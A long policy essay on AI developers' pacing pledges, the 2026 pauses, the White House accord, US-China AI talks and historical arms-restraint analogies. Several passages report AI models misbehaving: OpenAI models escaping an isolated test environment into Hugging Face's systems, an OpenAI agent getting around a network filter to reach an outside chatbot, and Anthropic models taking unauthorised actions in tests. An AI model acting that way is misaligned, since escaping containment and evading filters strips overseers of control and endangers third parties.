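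This reading is disputed, and the dispute probably can't be resolved, because nobody has produced a written version of the promise, which would have needed to define "meaningfully" and "the frontier." Amodei may have described a strategy that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have been content to let them think it was one. The people with a grievance were investors and supporters. Nobody has shown that Anthropic promised OpenAI or Google anything, so there is no known agreement with them that Claude 3 could have broken.

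### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a different, written promise to the public in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It committed to halt work on new models if their capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a third version that weakened this pledge, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported at the time.

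Anthropic announced this exit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change the policy, but he calls the decision a "gut punch". He thinks that from then on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He thinks admitting this is better than pretending, but he regrets the loss because, by Anthropic's own account, its softly binding commitments had improved safety and helped persuade others to adopt similar policies.

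An earlier change to the same policy was harder to notice. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each risk level before training models at the level below, but it later dropped this promise. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, critics accused it of having done so quietly. The summary of changes on its website didn't highlight the point, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic could therefore say it had disclosed the change, but a rival relying on the old promise might well have missed it. A usable exit clause between Alder and Birch would require a direct message to the other company.

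### Accidents and pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The breach was an accident, since nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this, and OpenAI could not have warned its rivals about it until it knew its models were responsible.

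OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" risk level, at which the company has promised to stop development until its controls improve. Several outside experts told Fortune that the accident may have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote at the end of July, though it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. The policy leaves the judgement to OpenAI, so outside critics could not settle the matter.

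Employees of AI companies published their petition to Washington, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They didn't ask any company to slow down, so a company whose chief executive had signed could start its largest training run the next day without contradicting the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

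Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the following weeks. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. In one case, according to Fortune (2026), its Mythos 5 model kept to an initial belief that it was in a simulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and hardened its test systems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had its product teams stop building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back.

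Those criteria determined when the reassignments would end, and most of the industry's promises have no such condition. But Anthropic set the criteria for itself and described the episode publicly only afterwards. In the same announcement, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

Some delays that summer were involuntary. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A company that inferred its rivals' restraint from their release dates would have been misled.

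### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that some useful forms of company coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

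*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timing and wording of the replies, which all came on the same Saturday. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

| Who (US Eastern time) | Words | Specific promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic (10 a.m.) | "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" | Embedded evaluators | Keeping evaluators out, or giving them much less access than employees |
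| Musk, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (about 11 a.m.) | "Dario is right" | None | Nothing |
| Altman, OpenAI (12:30 p.m.) | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Independent evaluators | Keeping evaluators out |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (7 p.m.) | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | None | Nothing |

Berkowitz wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls for a slowdown across the industry. Berkowitz must have meant recent calls, since Musk signed the 2023 letter.

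The four men posted on social media or their own websites. They agreed that AI development should slow down, but none of them named a speed, a date or a model too capable to build. Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Governments were less enthusiastic. According to Alberto, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

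Anthropic and Google continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One of Google's managers had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

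Amodei's September essay did not promise to stop releases, so a later release does not by itself breach it. Hassabis had promised even less. A release date is also poor evidence about pacing, because Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay came out. How fast a company's models improve would be better evidence. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. That fits badly with the spirit of the essay, but much of that year came before it, and Amodei had given no figure to compare the finding with.

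On the one point where he did make a specific promise, Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work.

### OpenAI's pause and the White House accord

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of the month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

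OpenAI made these decisions unilaterally and had not asked rivals to match them. Opus 5.5 came out two days after the agent's escape. In terms of the payoffs used earlier for Alder and Birch, OpenAI was the developer that held back while its rival moved ahead. In its November proposal, OpenAI cited the pause as an example of deciding "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

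On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The reported terms concern how a company supervises itself. They do not restrict when it may train or release a model, so a signatory could comply without slowing down.

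The accord is nevertheless the closest thing to a public agreement among the leading American developers, because rivals signed the same text. There appears to be no public agreement in which frontier developers promise one another to delay, limit or take turns at a step. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only information sharing. The plaintiffs in the class action over the alleged slowdown claim that there was an agreement. The companies themselves have published a series of separate statements, some clearly written in reply to others.

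### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its next pretraining run in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. It said that it had "recently" decided to delay a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. Tech Trenches found the passage among the risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Amodei announced the delay more widely on 30 November.

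He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

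The delay breaches no commitment, and Anthropic would struggle to breach the delay itself, because it kept the right to decide when the work is good enough. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. The objection is fair, but the claim of a delay is more believable in a prospectus than in a blog post, because a company that lies to investors risks being sued. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

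WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, and index funds had to buy the stock regardless because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close.

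A costly signal is an action that would be too damaging for a company that didn't mean what it said. Anthropic's best candidate is probably its handling of the Mythos model. In April it published a 244-page system card without releasing the model to the public, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts, and offered access only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Amodei later wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals and customers could see that the model was not on the market. To prove that it had delayed a training run, though, Anthropic would have to show somebody its plans and computer records. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, say that in AI signalling generally, the openness that makes a signal credible can conflict with privacy and security.

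### What anyone did about it

None of these cases is a clear, deliberate breach of a promise between companies, and no developer in these cases publicly accused a rival of one. Pressure on the developers came mostly from investors, employees, journalists and bloggers.

The easiest response to a suspected breach is to ask the other developer privately, so that it can explain an accident or correct a misreading before anyone retaliates. Developers haven't said that they ask each other such questions, and OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards suggests that it hasn't had many useful answers. The private questions about Claude 3 came from outsiders, and Anthropic employees replied that there had been no commitment. Anthropic could have settled the argument more effectively by publishing what it had and hadn't promised.

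Publicity has worked better at exposing changes than at reversing them. Critics drew attention to Claude 3, the quiet change to the scaling policy and the removal of the pause pledge, and Anthropic went ahead each time. Publicity could still affect a company's next promise, by making the company either more careful to keep its word or less willing to commit itself. Mowshowitz's description of the third scaling policy suggests that publicity has led Anthropic to promise less.

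Staff have more influence because they are hard to replace. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the employees' July statement. One was the poster known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether this was a "success story". The evidence for this is weak, because both companies had just watched their models attack real targets, which would have been reason enough to stop and repair their test systems. Roon hoped that next time they would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The employees didn't ask for these pauses in their statement, though it may have made pausing easier to defend internally.

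Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if" the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". He asked rivals to check themselves for the same fault. This is gentler than the coordinated pausing scheme described earlier, in which one developer's failed test stops its rivals too. Amodei's approach punishes nobody, so a company has less reason to hide its accidents.

Anthropic committed to evaluators in September, and Altman offered the same within days, which is the clearest example of one company matching another. The commitment was easy to match because it was specific and didn't require OpenAI to wait. When OpenAI made the much bigger sacrifice of pausing its training later that month, no rival announced a pause of its own.

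### Clauses that let a company follow a rival down

A marginal-risk clause lets a company match a rival by relaxing a safeguard if the rival has already released a comparable model without one. When OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that it "may adjust our requirements" in that situation. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In a related change, under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

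The argument for these clauses is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from Alder's model, Birch prevents little harm by refusing the same help, and it loses customers. The argument is weaker when the danger is losing control of a model, because a second poorly controlled model adds its own risk of disaster, whatever Alder has done with the first.

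Such a clause could stop Alder from dropping the safeguard if Alder expects to gain only by being the one company without it, because that advantage disappears once Birch follows. But the threat has no effect on a company that doesn't mind being followed. A developer that gives away its weights to gain users may not care whether Birch's paid service becomes less strict, and it may never have promised any safeguard.

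A marginal-risk clause also multiplies the effect of one company's choice. Suppose five companies use a safeguard, and each has a 10% chance of dropping it in a given year for its own reasons. Without the clauses, an average of 0.5 companies a year would drop it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If every other company then used its clause to drop the safeguard too, the average would rise to about two companies a year. By this measure, the clauses would do more good than harm only if they deterred companies enough to cut that 10% chance to about 2%.

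This example shows the clauses at their worst because it assumes that every company relaxes its safeguards as soon as the rules allow. OpenAI's conditions would slow that down, and its requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a floor. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and the floor depends on the least careful company. A strict reading of "comparable" matters a great deal because a dozen or so Chinese developers are outside any shared rule, and some of them are only a few months behind. On balance, these clauses seem more likely to spread one company's departure to others than to prevent it.

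Birch could respond without lowering anyone's standards by publishing what Alder did, ending its sharing of safety tests with Alder, or asking large customers to insist on the missing safeguard. If Birch must relax its own standards, it could do so for 60 days at a time and require a justification for each renewal, so that one bad release doesn't lower them permanently.

### Regulatory capture and marketing

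In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. After the September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show they wanted capture or an "election-season psyop". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a more specific charge in November. He argued that rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents keep out new competitors, and that Amodei had not said who would restrain the regulator.

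The accusation that Anthropic uses safety as marketing relies mostly on timing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post from June 2026, points out that Anthropic had a binding commitment when it was worth $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion, and that its June call for a slowdown came three days after a call to go public. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic has always used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself and has paid too little attention to the ordinary harms of chatbots.

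Dates alone don't prove much here, because Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything it says about safety will fall close to some financial event. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin in judging that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes things worse, because their presence makes building dangerous AI look respectable.

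Amodei replies that Anthropic has kept warning about the risks even when people accused it of hype and regulatory capture, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. His proposals partly support him. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting compliance shield companies from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. A company interested only in capture would normally want the opposite. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would also fall hardest on companies with the best models, including Anthropic.

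This reply answers Sacks's objection better than Le Pogam's. Mandatory audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, so they are a heavier burden on a small developer that reaches the frontier, even if Amodei is sincere. As for the dare, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay both came before any law required them. Neither has yet lasted as long as Anthropic's restraint over Mythos, and Sacks could reasonably ask for evidence from someone other than the companies.

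## Informal arms restraint between states, and what it suggests for AI

Rival states made promises that no court could enforce long before AI companies did, and some of those promises concerned weapons. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) describes informal deals as the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They range from simple oral bargains to detailed executive agreements.

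A government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more believable. It also has to get the treaty ratified, and in the United States that takes two-thirds of the Senate. An informal promise needs no ratification, so governments can make it quickly and secretly, and they can change or drop it later with less embarrassment. In October 1962, for example, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba after President John F. Kennedy publicly offered not to invade the island and his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy had days to end the crisis, and he didn't want his NATO allies to hear about the promise on Turkey.

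The drawback of informality is a weaker commitment. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding terms, or leave out monitoring and dispute procedures, when promises between states are already hard to believe. He argues that a state caught breaking a treaty loses reputation, but the victim doesn't gain what the violator loses. Two states that each think they may one day have to break a promise can therefore both prefer a weaker one.

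### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912–13

In March 1912, Britain and Germany were six years into a race to build dreadnoughts, the largest battleships of the time. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, suggested in Parliament that both countries take a "holiday" from building them in 1913. He expected Germany to start three ships that year and Britain to start five in response. If Germany started none, neither would Britain. In October 1913, he made a more precise offer to delay four British ships by 12 months if Germany delayed two by the same period.

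Each side could have checked the other fairly easily. A battleship took two or three years to build, in a shipyard full of workers, and both parliaments voted on the money in public. Even so, the British government had feared in 1909 that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and the fear turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

Germany never accepted. The Kaiser replied privately that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and German officials objected that it would leave shipyards idle while other countries kept building. A pause would also have preserved Britain's lead, which Germany was building its fleet to challenge. The race eased somewhat before the First World War, but mainly because Germany began spending more on its army.

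### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In March 1958, just after a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. All three countries hurried to finish their tests, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. None of the three tested again for almost three years.

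The countries that had paused nuclear testing had no joint written agreement. Eisenhower said in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies claimed to have stopped.

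Nobody could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, because instruments abroad would pick up the fallout and the shock waves. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Geneva talks stalled over how many inspections that required. There was also room to disagree about what counted as a test. From 1960 the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos secretly ran about three dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which the US government considered too small to count.

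On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest explosion ever made. In July, Khrushchev had told his scientists to prepare. The Soviet Union withdrew openly rather than cheating in secret, but two days' notice was too little for the United States, which needed months to respond. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but it did not begin atmospheric tests until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement.

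In the repeated game between Alder and Birch, a long restart time weakens the threat behind an agreement just as slow detection does. The moratorium collapsed despite having almost no detection lag. A pause in AI training could fail in the same way if Alder kept its data, code and chips ready to start within the hour while Birch moved its engineers to other work. Kennedy's conclusion was "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to check.

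### Keeping to SALT II without ratifying it, 1979–86

President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1979. It allowed each country a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles.

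After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had called it "fatally flawed", but in 1982 he said the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries then largely kept to the treaty's limits, although it had never come into force. In 1985 Reagan retired a missile submarine to make room for a new one under the limits.

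The detailed text made this easier. The two countries had agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. They had also agreed to count every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if they had ever tested that type with several. An observer could therefore count missiles from space without looking inside them.

The restraint was incomplete. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers when it signed, and never made the cut of roughly 250 that ratification would have required. Reagan also accused it of deploying a second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials called the SS-25 an upgrade of an old missile. Birch could use the same defence if it retrained a model and kept its name. Reagan renounced the limits in May 1986, and in November the United States exceeded the 1,320 limit by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles.

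By then the limits had lasted more than seven years, longer than the treaty was meant to run. Both countries could keep to them with little sacrifice, since each could still add new weapons by retiring old ones. American military planners also thought the Soviet Union could add warheads faster if the limits ended.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, US officials worried about the thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across a collapsing Soviet Union. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced broadly similar steps eight days later, and Bush and the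 new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added more in January 1992. By comparison, START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

The initiatives had no inspections, no agreed text and no initial count of weapons. Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete. By then Russia had also brought the Soviet Union's short-range weapons back from the other republics, but nobody outside Russia could work out how many it kept, because estimates of the original Soviet stock run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. American officials later accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to destroy, and the lack of records made that dispute very hard to settle.

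Even so, thousands of weapons left service, because both governments wanted to be rid of them. American planners had little use for short-range missiles in Germany after the Cold War, and Moscow wanted its warheads back under central control.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, along with their first limits on missiles and missile defences. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could raise questions and complaints in private. The commission had no judge and no power to punish violations.

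It was good at clearing up misunderstandings. American officials asked about Soviet silos that seemed to be for extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control centres, and later evidence supported this. Soviet officials complained that shelters over American silos under construction hid the work from satellites, and the United States eventually changed its practice. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted it was late in dismantling some old launchers and agreed to catch up.

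The commission couldn't make a government admit to a deliberate breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, but this one was deep inside. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar tracked objects in space. Only in 1989 did the government agree to tear it down, when the Soviet foreign minister conceded that it violated the treaty. The commission never settled the SS-25 dispute either, because both sides already knew the facts and disagreed about the definition.

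AI developers have no such commission. If they had one, OpenAI could have used it to ask about its rivals' standards when it paused training in September. Competition law would restrict what rival companies could discuss there, but governments could meet more freely.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Visible hardware | Pace of change | Parties that mattered | Gain from a short lead | Result |
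|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday | Yes | Slow | Two, with others building | High for Germany | Never began |
| Test moratorium | Mostly | Moderate | Three, plus France | High by 1961 | Collapsed after nearly three years |
| SALT II limits | Yes | Slow | Two | Low | Lasted over seven years |
| Nuclear initiatives | Poorly | Slow | Two | Very low | Largely carried out, with doubts about Russia |
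| Frontier AI | Data centres yes, training no | Very fast | Two states, a dozen or more companies | Disputed, possibly very high | |

Four cases are too few to isolate any one cause of restraint. Still, visible hardware clearly isn't enough, since states reached no agreement on the most visible weapons, while both sides gave up the least visible ones. Monitoring mattered most where a state was tempted to cheat.

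The value of a short lead best explains the results. A few months' head start with nuclear artillery was worth almost nothing in 1991, whereas Khrushchev wanted new warheads and a show of strength over Berlin. In AI, that value depends on the step a developer reaches first. Releasing a product six weeks early brings in some revenue, but being first to a model that could build its own successors might bring a lasting advantage. The nuclear initiatives suggest starting with restraint on things neither government wants anyway, such as AI models that build their successors without human involvement.

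AI also changes much faster than missiles did. SALT II's numerical limits stayed useful for seven years. In AI, the same span would cover GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. An agreement between developers would have to be short-term or use limits that change over time.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what the chips inside are computing. Some of the chips aren't in the country that uses them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates new American rules aimed at such rentals.

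The number of parties is a reason to involve governments. Alder and Birch can't bind a dozen Chinese companies, but the United States and China could each bind their own. Other countries would then matter as France did in 1960, because an outsider's progress gives a signatory an excuse to leave.

The naval holiday also shows why the country in second place may refuse a pause. Germany saw the proposal as an offer to stay behind Britain. China has voiced a similar suspicion about American AI executives' calls to slow down, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). By the time of SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, so neither had to accept permanent second place.

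### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

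The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first session in September. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one has "AI". The two governments promised another exchange no later than November.

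Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Before the channel could work, he said, both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, Washington could hardly have warned Beijing before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

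Chinese commentary raised the same problem. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wrote that the two sides had to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, how soon to report it, what to share and what should happen when a government doesn't report. The last item goes beyond a hotline, because it would attach a consequence to silence. (The name, Yuyuan Tantian in Latin letters, belongs to a commentary account linked to Chinese state television.)

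Bessent's aims were more modest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have no illusions about their differences (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. That is much broader than the 2024 statement, but also vaguer. China's account of the meeting referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. The two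 sides might not agree whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Because the presidents had already discussed AI in Shenzhen, both governments could claim to have kept the September promise even if their officials never met.

These understandings do not delay any training run or release. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

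The two governments are also arguing about an alleged breach. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said that this violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export limits on gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need. A researcher at the ministry said that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China was showing some patience, according to The Straits Times. For now, Beijing is treating the new rules as a disagreement over what the understandings mean. It can be patient because it can quickly restore the mineral limits.

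### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027 and will host its summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on them, and AI must be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

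These are safety standards rather than a sequencing agreement, since none of them makes a developer wait. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish drafts before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the compact would include the United States and China, but that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit. If the current doubling rate holds, AI models will be able to handle tasks about eight times longer by then.

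### Halt first, slow down at home, or keep going

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown, Lifland writes. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

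One of the deals that Lifland suggests comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

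Amodei would slow down at home through legislation and company action. In his November essay, he applauds the incident channel and wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His September essay proposed working with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". He also supports action against model theft and against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs.

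Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and the United States could get a good part of his extra year or two from its own lead. If safety takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead is long enough, and a deal with China becomes necessary.

A third view is that any restraint would give China the lead. Trump rejected a slowdown for that reason. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

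This is right about a long halt by one country but probably wrong about short delays. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips falls behind by only about 30% of a step.

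A complete halt is riskier. The AI Futures plan would leave roughly a year for negotiations, by Gan's estimate of how fast a follower could catch up. The nuclear initiatives got an answer in only eight days, but a treaty with inspections is more like START, which took nine years. The other side may also refuse to join a halt. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same, but it kept testing, and he ended his moratorium after 18 months.

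Amodei's aims of restricting China's access to chips and reaching agreements with it are in tension, but they are compatible. China already says that new chip limits violate its understandings with Trump. But Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including while it negotiated and observed the SALT limits. China would probably want something in return for accepting second place, and Amodei offers little in either of his essays.

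### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a harsher answer to a rival that races ahead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power will attack another if both would be destroyed. If one state seemed close to AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back from seeking dominance because it expected this response.

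If racing is very dangerous, Birch's threat to sabotage Alder's project is easier to believe than a threat to race against it, because sabotage doesn't require Birch to build anything dangerous. Sabotage also works without Alder's consent.

The main objection is that nobody can tell when a rival has crossed the line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and much of it happens inside companies, as Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and it couldn't undo an air strike. At the false-alarm rate used earlier for Alder and Birch, a state that acted on every alarm would have nearly an even chance of attacking an innocent rival within a year.

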